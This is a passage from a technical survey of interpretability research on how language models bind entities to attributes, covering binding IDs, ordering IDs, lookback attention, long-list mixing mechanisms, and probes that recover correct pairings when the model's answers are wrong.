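| Source of the replacement tags | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
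| Capitals, with all the names listed before all the countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and their biographies | 0.47 |
| No replacement | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

Tags from sentences about food work nearly as well as the task's own, which strongly suggests that the model uses much the same tags for both. The list of names followed by a list of countries shows that a person and a country can share an ID without appearing in the same clause.

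Exchanging attribute tags worked much less well for biographies, probably because each one is about a sentence long and the researchers changed only its first token. They hadn't expected it to work there. This limits how far the results apply to retrieval, since attributes in snippets are often long. "Has bought two warehouses on the Oslo waterfront" is closer to a biography than to "France", and a model may spread information about whom such an attribute belongs to over several tokens.

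### What happens when two tags are close together

The most important result for misbinding concerns the distance between tags. Feng and Steinhardt used the smaller LLaMA-13B to save computing. They first gave both pairs the same tag, and the model could no longer match the countries to the people. Then they added new tags, which they made by mixing tag differences from three-person texts in various proportions.

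When the new tags were far apart, accuracy returned to a high level, even for mixtures well outside the range of the original tags. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on whether the model can distinguish the tags, not on which tags are used. When the new tags were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing between two people.

This shows one way a model could attribute Lind's move to Berg without inventing anything. It could have both facts in its activations but be unable to tell which belongs to whom. The bias towards later attributes might then determine which one it chooses, although the experiment didn't test that.

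This experiment doesn't show that natural errors happen this way. The researchers put the tags close together themselves, and they didn't measure how far apart the tags are in texts that a model gets wrong. In their ordinary two-person texts, the model was right at least 99% of the time, so the tags it made on its own were evidently far enough apart. To attribute a real error to close tags, we would have to show that something in the text, such as many similar people, had pushed them together.

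The 50% figure is also partly a result of the scoring, which compares only the attributes in the text. A model that couldn't distinguish two owners would therefore get about half right, even if it might have named a third city or left the city out when writing freely.

### Tags as places in a sequence

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, concluded that the tags encode order. Their texts listed seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They collected the activations at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the boxes lay in order from first to seventh along one direction. They called a box's position along this direction its ordering ID.

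Dai and colleagues then moved the activation for Box Z along this direction without changing the text. After one step, the model's answer for the contents of Box Z was the stone. After two steps it was the map, and larger steps gave objects further down the list. The progression wasn't perfectly even. In that example, the third step gave the map again and the fourth skipped an object. They explain this by saying that each place in the order occupies a stretch of the line rather than a point, so a step can fall short of the next stretch or jump over it. This suggests that a small disturbance would produce a neighbouring object more often than a distant one.

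Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction records a box's place in the list or how many tokens into the text the box appears. They put filler phrases of various lengths in front of the list, which moved every box to a later token but left the order unchanged. Values along the direction tracked the order closely and had almost no correlation with the length of the filler.

The study looked only at activations in the question, so it can't say how the order gets into the activations for the list.

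### The attention heads that fetch the answer

Other researchers asked which parts of the model use this information. Within each layer, attention consists of many separate heads. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the heads that LLaMA-7B uses for the seven-box task by disrupting the connections between heads and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. They found 72 heads in four groups, which work in sequence:

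1. At the earlier mention of the box, heads gather information from the surrounding clause.
2. At the box's label in the question, heads pick up the position of the right object.
3. At the last token before the answer, heads receive that position.
4. Also at the last token, heads use the position to attend to the object and copy its name.

The best evidence that the middle groups carry a position comes from patching. In one text, the answer was "computer", the third object. In another, the question was about the first box, and the third object was a cross. When the researchers copied the output of the position-carrying heads from the first text into the second, the model tended to answer "cross". The heads had transferred the position of the answer, not the computer itself or the label of its box.

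These 72 heads alone answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the whole model, compared with 14% for guessing. So LLaMA-7B got a third of these simple questions wrong even with the mechanism in place. Two versions further trained on arithmetic reached 82% using largely the same heads. Patching the output of the last group from either version into the original model raised the original's accuracy to that version's level. Since that output contains the answer, this doesn't prove that the original's weakness lay in the last step. Patching the heads that pass on the position also helped, which suggests that some of the errors began with a poor position signal.

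### Looking back twice

The fullest account of the process comes from Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. Their stories have two characters, each of whom fills a container. Bob, for instance, fills a bottle with beer, and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what one character believes a container holds. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, they describe this sequence:

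1. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID for first or second. For characters and containers, these IDs have their effect in layers 20 to 34.
2. Copies of the character's and the container's IDs join the activations at the drink (layers 33 to 38). They serve as an address.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, copies of their IDs go to the last token, where they serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the drink's own ordering ID, "second".
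4. That ID becomes a new pointer. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses it to find the second drink and fetch the word "coffee".

To test the last step, the researchers ran the model on another story whose answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned there, and copied the activation at the last token into the story about Bob and Carla. When they copied it from a layer after 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as one would expect if the activation already contained the word itself. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer". Beer wasn't the right answer to either question, but it was the first drink in the story about Bob and Carla, so they must have copied a pointer to the first drink.

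Because the model looks back twice, a pairing error could begin at either step. The model could fail to match Carla to her drink's address, or it could match them correctly and then fetch the wrong word. The study doesn't show whether either happens in practice, because Prakash and colleagues analysed only models that did well on the task, and only stories those models had answered correctly.

Feng and Steinhardt had guessed that attention heads compare the tags. A head computes its attention by multiplying a query vector from the current token with key vectors from earlier tokens, so matching tags could raise the result. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) isolated small parts of these vectors that carry binding information in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B.

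Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, changed the tags inside the heads directly. In Gemma 2 9B, changing the tag in the query redirected the heads' main attention to the other object in 47% of cases, against 6% for a random change. Changing the query and the keys together largely cancelled the effect, as expected if the heads match the query's tag to a key's tag. This pattern was barely visible in Gemma 3 12B. In two Llama models, only the keys had much influence, and changing both the query and the keys did not cancel the effect. Attention seems to use the tags in some way, but tag matching fits the results well in only one of the four models.

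Their texts also contained an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes. After reading it, the models kept the original pairings in their activations and computed the effect of the swap mainly when the question arrived. If models process news about people the same way, an outdated pairing would remain in the activations, and the model could retrieve it by mistake.

The tags don't appear everywhere in a model's activations. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) examined the "verbalizable workspace", a part of the activations that accounts for only 6–7% of their variance but has a decisive effect on which concepts the model writes about. It reports that changing this part did not alter which entity the model assigned to which role. A tool that read only the workspace might therefore find "Berg", "Lind" and "Bergen" there without revealing who had moved.

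### Direct binding

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which the model doesn't use binding IDs. They asked Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions, to classify a film review, and listed the options before the review. In one prompt, C stood for "Negative" and A for "Positive", and in another the letters were swapped, so the model had to track which letter went with which option.

Feng and Steinhardt copied activations from one prompt to the other at only two tokens per option, the final piece of the word ("ative" in "Negative") and the blank that follows it. Almost all the answers changed to fit the other prompt. Under the binding-ID account, they should have stayed the same, because both prompts had the same options in the same order and the copied activations should have been interchangeable. The activations at the option must therefore have included the letter itself, which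 Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

Direct binding has no abstract tags to confuse, so an error would more likely arise earlier, when the model writes the owner's identity into the activations at the attribute. For "Lind moved to Bergen", the model would store something like "Berg's" instead of "Lind's" at the word "Bergen". Nobody has shown which method models use for ordinary news prose, or whether they use both.

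### Where the accounts disagree about order

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from timing. Feng and Steinhardt found that position hardly matters, while the 2024 study of the seven-box circuit concluded that LLaMA-7B relies mainly on position. Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations after the model had tagged them. Their result shows that the model can read a tag wherever it is, but not how the model chose the tag, which they say they did not study. The model could have given the first pair its tag because that pair came first.

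"Position" could also mean an object's place in the list or its distance in tokens from the start of the text. In the seven-box texts, the third object was always about the same number of tokens from the start, so the patching result fits both meanings. The filler test by Dai and colleagues favours place in the list.

In a later study, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts of several sentences in which each person had several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found a grid with one axis for the person and one for the type of attribute. Moving an attribute's activation across the grid changed its score smoothly, and one attribute replaced another at the borders between cells. When the text introduced birthplace before home for the first person and reversed them for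 the others, the grid kept largely the same layout. The numbering of attribute types therefore seems to follow the order in which the text first introduces them, not their order in each later sentence.

Researchers still dispute whether order is the binding itself or only one part of it. Moving a box along the ordering direction is enough to change the model's answer about its contents, which supports the first view. But Dai and colleagues found in 2024 that the order of objects and boxes correlated nearly as strongly when the text only mentioned them and put nothing in any box. Order alone therefore can't distinguish coffee in Box Z from coffee merely mentioned near it. Direct binding doesn't fit a purely order-based account either, since the order of the options was identical in both prompts. Later work, summarised in the 2026 paper, finds a mixture of order and other cues.

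The difference matters for a sentence like the one about Berg and Lind, where Berg is the first person and Bergen is the first place. A model that numbered people and places separately and matched first with first would pair Berg with Bergen, which is the error in the example. Real models are probably less crude. In the 2024 study, objects tended to lie closest to their own box along the ordering direction even when some boxes held several objects and others one, so the numbering can't be a simple count. Still, these experiments mostly use lists that put each entity next to its attribute, so order is nearly always a reliable guide, whereas news prose often names someone without giving them the attribute in question.

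### Which models the results cover

The experiments from 2023 and 2024 are now history as far as the models go. Later researchers repeated parts of them on newer ones.

| Account | First models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Binding IDs | LLaMA and Pythia families (2023) | Gemma 2 9B, with weaker or different effects in Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B |
| Ordering IDs | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B and Pythia 6.9B (2024) | Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 8B |
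| Entity-tracking circuit | LLaMA-7B and three further-trained versions (2024) | Comparable circuits in the Gemma and Llama models of the first row |
| Lookback | Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B (2025) | Similar pointer heads in Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Direct binding | Tulu-13B (2023) | None in these studies |

Feng and Steinhardt found that exchanging tags worked better in larger models within the two model families they tested, which suggests that the mechanism doesn't disappear with scale. The weak result in Gemma 3 12B makes this less certain. Researchers still use tag exchanges to study how the mechanism arises in training, as in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). All of these methods require access to a model's activations, so the work has relied on open-weight models, and none of the models in the table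 is among the strongest of 2026.

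## Causal experiments with long lists: why pairings blur as entities multiply

A search about one person can return snippets that name twenty people. The experiments described so far mostly used two to seven entities, and the models could often find an attribute by its position in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) extended the lists to twenty entries and found that position becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list, where models rely more on two other methods.

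### Three ways to reach the same answer

Their simplest example reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea." If the question is what Tim loves, a model could arrive at "tea" by any of three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism uses Tim's place in the list. Tim is in the fourth pair, so the model fetches the item from the fourth pair.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name itself. The model looks for the item whose activations contain "Tim".
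- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the word "tea". The pointer comes from that word in the first place, and the model has picked it up at an earlier step.

Since all three lead to "tea", the answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. To make them lead to different answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a second text: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea." This time the question is what Ann loves. They then patched the residual stream from the second text into the first at the last token, just before the model retrieved its answer.

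| What the copied activations contribute | What it matches in the first text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The position "second" | The second pair, Joe and jam | jam |
| The name "Ann" | Ann's own pair, Ann and ale | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | The word "pie", now in Pete's pair | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | Tim's pair, as before | tea |

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the activations already contained the finished answer. To rule this out, the researchers changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first text. After the patch, the model did not answer "cod", but it did when they patched one layer later. The activations at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer to "cod" rather than the word itself, and the pointer failed because the first text did not contain that word.

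### Why "Who loves tea?" is a different problem

Attention carries information only forwards through a text, so the model can copy Tim's name into the activations at "tea". When asked "What does Tim love?", the model can look for activations that contain "Tim", find them at "tea", and answer "tea".

That method fails for "Who loves tea?". The model computed the activations at "Tim" before it reached "tea", so they can't contain "tea", and searching for that word won't lead to Tim. While reading the list, the model therefore also copies a pointer to "Tim" into the activations at "tea". To answer the question, it looks up the earlier "tea" and uses the pointer stored there to retrieve the name.

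Blocking attention between chosen tokens confirmed this. On questions that need the pointer, accuracy fell to 6% when the key word in the question could not attend to either its earlier mention or the token after it. On questions that the lexical mechanism can answer, accuracy was still 90% when the key word could not attend to any entity in the list, because the question already supplies the name and the model doesn't need to collect it.

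A snippet's word order may therefore matter. "Lind moved to Bergen" puts the owner first, so a model can use Lind's name to answer a question about him. "The 400,000-kroner fine went to Anna Berg" puts the attribute first, so a model would need the pointer to answer a question about what Berg paid. The experiments don't show whether either order causes more errors in practice.

### What happens in the middle of the list

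The full experiments used ten templates, such as objects in boxes or musicians at a festival, with lists of up to twenty groups of two or three entities each. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two of the templates on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all ten templates on two of the smaller models.

At the beginning and end of the list, the patched models almost always gave the positional answer. In the middle, they gave it only about 20% of the time, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. Models relied mainly on the pointer (the reflexive mechanism) when the answer came first in its group and on the name (the lexical mechanism) when it came last.

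Many of the other answers matched none of the three mechanisms but clustered around the entry that the copied position indicated, becoming rarer with distance. If the activations carried the position "ninth", for example, the model might give the eighth or tenth item. The positional signal was still present but too blurred to pick out one entry.

Longer lists also mean longer texts, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with sentences that named no entities until every text was as long as a twenty-entry one. The results hardly changed, so the number of entries seems to cause most of the blurring, and text length much less.

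They also put up to 500 tokens of filler between each pair of entries. The pattern stayed much the same even when the filler made the text ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional answers and near misses became slightly more common. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first entry. Search results are more like this padded text than like a compact list. But they chose filler that contained nothing to keep track of, while the prose around a name in a news article usually mentions other people and places.

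### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each entry i in the list a score:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the entries that position, name and pointer indicate. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so entries near i_P also receive part of the positional score. Its width σ is a quadratic function of i_P/n, where n is the length of the list, so the curve can be narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the name and the pointer each add to the score of only one entry. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with the entry. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1.

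To fit the formula, the researchers patched Gemma 2 2B 150 times for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. They set aside 30% of the combinations for choosing and testing the fit. The table shows how closely the predicted probabilities matched the model's own, on a scale where 1 means they are identical. In this template each group names a musician, a genre and an instrument, in that order.

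| Version of the formula | Question asks for musician | Genre | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Position narrowed to a single entry | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position alone, as a single entry | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
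| Equal probability for every entry | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's headline figure of 95% agreement is the full formula's average score. It measures how similar two sets of probabilities are, not the share of correct answers, and giving every option equal probability already scores about 0.50. The ablations are still informative. Removing the pointer lowers the score most when the answer comes first, and removing the name lowers it most when the answer comes last, which fits the direction of attention. On Qwen2.5 7B, the full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

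In ordinary text, the position, name and pointer all indicate the same entry, but the patches make them conflict. The experiments therefore show what a model uses when one of these cues fails. When the researchers made position agree with either the name or the pointer, the model consistently gave the right answer. If the copied name or pointer had no counterpart in the list, the model relied on position alone, and its answers scattered around the entry at that position.

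### Crowded addresses

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, offers an explanation for why position blurs in long lists, based on distances between activations. Zhou gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and measured how the activations changed when the question switched from one fact to another. Averaging this change over many lists produced a vector for moving from one position to another, such as from the first fact to the second. Zhou then added these vectors to questions about new lists of four facts, with new names and foods. Qwen2.5 7B switched to the intended fact in 84.1% of cases, Gemma 3 4B in 53.9% and Llama 3.1 8B in 36.2%. It seems that the models represent each position in the order at a particular location in activation space, which they reuse from one text to the next.

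These addresses follow the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but the subject of the second fact. In at least 96% of cases with such lists, the activations were closer to the address for the fact's place than to the one for the name's place.

In lists of up to eight facts, the addresses moved closer together further down the list. The closer an address was to its nearest neighbour, the less reliably Zhou could direct a model to it. Zhou models this as noise. If d is the distance to the nearest other address and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the model picks the wrong fact with probability at least 1 − Φ(d/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When d is four times σ, the minimum error rate is 2.3%. Halving d raises it to 16%.

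Zhou found that tags crowd together without intervention, whereas Feng and Steinhardt had to push them together. But the transfer scores measure how well an edit redirects the answer, so they don't show that crowding causes the errors models make on unedited text.

### What this implies for snippets

If models treat snippets roughly as they treat lists, wrong attributes should often come from someone mentioned nearby, and errors should be more common for people introduced in the middle of the context. The lexical mechanism should also help less when people share a name, because "Anna Berg" matches both the cardiologist and the developer.

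This example uses invented numbers to show how these effects might combine. Suppose the question is about the tenth person in a list. The positional term gives 2 points to the tenth person, 1.8 each to the ninth and eleventh, and none to the fifteenth. A matching name adds 4 points. A softmax over only these four people gives the following results.

| Whose name matches the question | Probability of choosing the right person |
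|---|---|
| Nobody's | 36% |
| The tenth person's only | 97% |
| The tenth and the fifteenth | 86% |
| The tenth and the eleventh | 54% |

A namesake would therefore cause the most confusion when listed next to the person being described, and a search by name tends to put namesakes next to each other.

This explanation is extrapolated from experiments on templated lists with short answers, usually a single word. A profile contains many attributes, and each may need its own lookup. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that CodeLlama-13B gathered a box's contents only when the question named that box, rather than keeping a running record for each box. A model that processed snippets this way could pair one attribute correctly and the next one wrongly.

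### Do wrong answers come from neighbours?

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) is the most direct test of whether unpatched models confuse neighbouring entries. It gave small open models a list of entities with one-word tasks, then 256 tokens of unrelated text, then a question about one entity's task. Across seven models, wrong answers came from a neighbouring entry no more often than chance would predict.

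An entry's position in the list did predict whether the model would get it wrong. Position alone scored between 0.593 and 0.843 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, and adding the similarity between the entities' activations raised the score by less than 0.005. The unrelated text before the question may have affected which wrong answers the models gave. It may also explain why accuracy was highest at the start of the list but did not recover at the end, whereas it did in the models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied.

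The evidence that models confuse neighbouring entities is less direct. When Dai and colleagues shifted activations along the ordering direction, the model answered with neighbouring objects. In the picture test by Xu and colleagues, adjacent objects accounted for somewhat more of the errors than expected by chance. Bogdan and Lindsey found one kind of sentence that makes neighbours hard to separate: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." Many models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, struggled to say what Bob prepares, though Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer. Journalists write sentences like this, for instance when one person founded a company and another runs it.

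### Is the middle the worst place?

The studies agree that pairings are most reliable at the start of a list, but they differ on the rest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that relying on position worked about equally well at both ends. In Zhou's lists, the first fact was the easiest to retrieve, and the last was usually only slightly easier than those in the middle.

The start of a list may be easier to recall because the model reads in one direction. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), researchers trained two other kinds of network to recall lists. A recurrent network that generates text from left to right recalled the beginning almost perfectly, while T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, showed no advantage for the beginning.

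Repetition seems to make items in the middle of a list harder to recall. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that Mamba, a model design that doesn't use attention, recalled middle items less well when every fact used the verb "likes" and better when the verbs varied. Search results about one kind of event, such as a series of fines or appointments, might cause similar trouble, although Mamba's memory works differently from a transformer's.

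Ravulapalli and Chadha also measured how many pairings a model can handle before its recall falls halfway to chance. Among 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, the median was 3 for those trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for newer ones. Larger models didn't always do better. In the older Pythia family, the figure stayed between 3 and 6 as size increased from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The strongest models of 2026 can presumably handle far more, and recall on real documents may follow a different pattern.

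### What happens when the names match

Tests of long contexts often add a second difficulty, because longer texts usually contain more material that resembles the answer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance still fell when the added text was replaced with blank space, and concludes that length alone does harm. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for retrieval.

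Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of other text. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5 1.5B was 96% to 100% accurate at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, Liu added sentences that gave other codes. Five small models stayed at least 97% accurate when all of these codes were for other nouns, but accuracy fell to between 25% and 52% when at least one was for the river.

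Attention is a likely explanation. A token's share of attention is e^s, where s is its attention score, divided by the sum of e^s over all tokens. Thousands of irrelevant tokens with low scores barely reduce the right sentence's share, but a competing sentence with an equal score can halve it. In Liu's data, attention on the right sentence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance the models lost, compared with 2% to 8% for length. Liu didn't alter the attention, so this is only a correlation. Adding blank space also hurt one model's performance on exam questions, so length may still matter for reasoning.

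But Liu's rival sentences make the question unanswerable, because even a perfect reader would have to guess if two identically worded sentences gave the river different codes. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), distractors that differed from the right sentence only in the number reduced accuracy to between 0% and 7%. When the distractors had a different label, such as "backup code", accuracy stayed at 100%. Each result comes from only 15 trials, but the difference suggests that a single distinguishing word can be enough for a model to find the right sentence.

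Models can also fail when the text makes the answer clear. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of changing values for up to 46 categories and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, and extra interference lowered it even when input length was fixed. Most errors were earlier values of the same category.

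Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested 39 models on similar streams in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy fell from 94% to 25% for the first value and from 94% to 3% for the latest. But models varied widely. OpenAI's o1 was nearly perfect on first values and poor on latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both.

When the question was about the latest value, 56.1% of errors were other values from the right category and only 0.7% came from a different category. The 0.7% figure is weak evidence that models rarely confuse entities with different names, because the categories were things like visual art and programming languages, and a value from the wrong one would have been obviously absurd. A mix-up between Berg and Lind would not stand out in this way, since either could plausibly have moved to Bergen.

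### Similar names and different designs

How much a shared name matters may depend on the model's design. Most transformers in the earlier experiments apply rotary position embedding (RoPE) the same way in every layer. RoPE makes attention sensitive to the distance between tokens. Newer designs are often hybrids, which vary RoPE between layers or omit it from some. Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the three-way patch on 22 models in *Shifting Mechanisms*. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in all 13 models with uniform RoPE and in none of the nine hybrids. Position's share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in Gemma 4 2B. Gemma 3 is also a hybrid, which might help explain why Oh and Demberg found so little tag matching there.

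To isolate the cause, Enouen and Galhotra compared models of 665 million parameters that differed only in these design choices. The hybrid omitted RoPE from the layers that can attend to the whole text. A classifier given the hybrid's activations for an item identified the item's place in the list 82.7% of the time, down from 94.8% with uniform RoPE, but still identified its partner almost perfectly.

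Each model then received four entries, each labelled with a four-word key, and was asked for one of the entries. The table shows accuracy as the keys became more alike.

| Words shared by the keys | Uniform RoPE | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| None of four | 97.0% | 88.2% |
| One | 90.8% | 73.0% |
| Two | 84.6% | 57.4% |
| Three | 70.8% | 52.6% |

On a different task, retrieving every value stored under one key, the hybrid scored 80.8% and the uniform model 35.0%. A hybrid model might therefore be better at collecting everything about "Anna Berg" but worse at keeping similar names apart. These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that the trade-off persists in large ones.

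This is the closest test of the prediction about shared names, but its keys always differed by at least one word. *The Position Curse* (2026) describes a benchmark that goes further, OpenAI's MRCR. It places two, four or eight identical requests in a long conversation and asks for one by number, so the wording can't identify it. Two people named Anna Berg, however, would differ in a title or a date rather than a number. Feng and Steinhardt's model could separate two Carols by country, but only in a text about two people.

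No one appears to have run the three-way patch on a long text where two people share a name and only such details separate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also gave each entity a single place in all these lists. Anna Berg appears in several snippets, as does her namesake, and it isn't clear which place in the order a model would assign her.

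## Probing experiments: whether the right pairing is still present when the answer is wrong

When a model wrongly writes that Berg moved to Bergen, its activations may still contain the right pairing of person and city. If so, a tool that finds this pairing might flag the sentence or even correct it.

### What a probe can show

To look for the pairing, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, without changing the model itself. For the Oslo example, they would run the model on many texts like the snippet about Berg and Lind, save the activations at a chosen token and layer, and train the probe to name the person who moved. They would then test the probe on new texts.

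A high probe score shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), for instance, a probe on the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B chose the right option more often than the model did.

A high probe score also doesn't prove that the model worked anything out. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight models engineering sketches written out as lists of shapes and numbers. They trained probes to tell whether a sketch had too few, enough or too many constraints to fix its shape. The probes scored between 0.718 and 0.739, where 1 is perfect, but probes on untrained copies of the models, with random weights, scored between 0.676 and 0.690. Most of the information was already in the text, and even a random network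 passes some of it on. Training the models made more difference for relations between two shapes, such as whether two lines are parallel, where it raised scores by 0.174 to 0.220.

### Activations that stay right when the answers don't

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, reported an early case of correct pairings behind wrong answers. They used Tulu-2-13B and short texts about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. Their method turns activations back into statements such as "Carol lives in Italy":

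1. Separate probes for names, countries, jobs and foods find the tokens that carry each.
2. A similarity measure compares the binding ID at each attribute with the one at each name.
3. The method pairs each attribute with the name that matches it best.

The second step was to find the part of the activations that holds the binding IDs. They first erased the pairing by moving both people's binding IDs to the midpoint between them, which reduced the model to chance. Then they looked for a change x at a name and a change y at an attribute that together restored the right answer. If F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answer, F(0, 0) is 0.5, and the second derivatives ∂²F/∂x∂y show which directions at a name go with which directions at an attribute. The top 50 of the 5,120 directions were enough to swap the pairings in a text.

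The table shows how often each method got all six facts in a text right.

| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% | 97% |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% |
| Stories in Spanish | 40% | 26% |
| Template sentences, after "Always answer the opposite" | 7% | 98% |
| Short stories, after the same instruction | 4% | 55% |
| Stories in Spanish, after the same instruction | 6% | 24% |
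| Stories in Spanish, after training the model to answer them wrongly | 0% | 9% |

The 9% in the last row understates how well the probes did, because a text counts as wrong if even one of its six facts is wrong. The probes scored 0.68 and the model scored 0 on a measure of overlap between the recovered facts and the true ones, where 1 is perfect.

In ordinary conditions, though, asking the model worked better than probing it. The researchers also caused the wrong answers themselves, by telling the model to answer wrongly or training it to. The results show that the right pairing can still be present in the model when its answer is wrong, but not that it usually is when the model makes a mistake by itself.

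A test of gender bias involved a more natural kind of error. The texts gave the jobs and genders of two people, and some went against stereotype. On those texts, both the model's answers and the probes were less accurate, but the probes' accuracy fell much less. Feng and colleagues infer that bias acts both when the model forms the pairing and when it answers. They also found that their similarity measure did not clearly separate the second and third people in a three-person text, so it would work poorly on a page of search results.

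### Natural errors in a list of eight

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied errors that models make without being prompted to. Each prompt listed eight nouns, each with a one-word task, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun's task. They drew new pairs for every prompt, so nothing from training could supply the answer, and no two nouns were the same. The experiment therefore excludes identity errors and intrusion from training, leaving only pairing errors.

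The experiment covered 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, a probe was trained on the activations at the last token of the question, using 400 prompts for training and choosing the best layer, and another 200 for testing. This procedure was run three times per model.

Random guessing among the eight listed tasks would be right 12.5% of the time. When the models answered wrongly, the probes identified the right task about a third of the time, which is 19.6 percentage points above chance on average (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6). Some of these correct identifications will have been lucky. In the other two-thirds of errors, the model may have lost the pairing or kept it in a form that this kind of probe can't extract.

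A probe could beat the baseline without finding any pairing. For example, if a model mostly failed on tasks late in the list, a probe that favoured late tasks would do well on the model's errors. To check for such shortcuts, the researchers kept each list unchanged and asked about all eight nouns in turn. A probe that ignored the question would be right one time in eight. The probes' accuracy exceeded that by 0.371 on average, and only the Pythia-410M probe failed to beat it. This query-swap control seems to include questions that the models answered correctly, so it is less direct evidence about their errors.

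| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy when the model was wrong | Probe's accuracy in the query swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.9% | too few errors | 97.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 94.3% | too few errors | 93.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68.7% | 51.9% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 27.6% | 51.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 53.5% | 65.3% | 75.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 27.3% | 13.8% | 21.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 25.9% | 63.9% | 71.4% |
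| Pythia-410M | 10.9% | 7.7% | 10.9% |

A second version of the experiment, with separately written code, four pairs and no filler, gave the same kind of result on eight models. When the models answered wrong, the probes still identified the right pairing in 47% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

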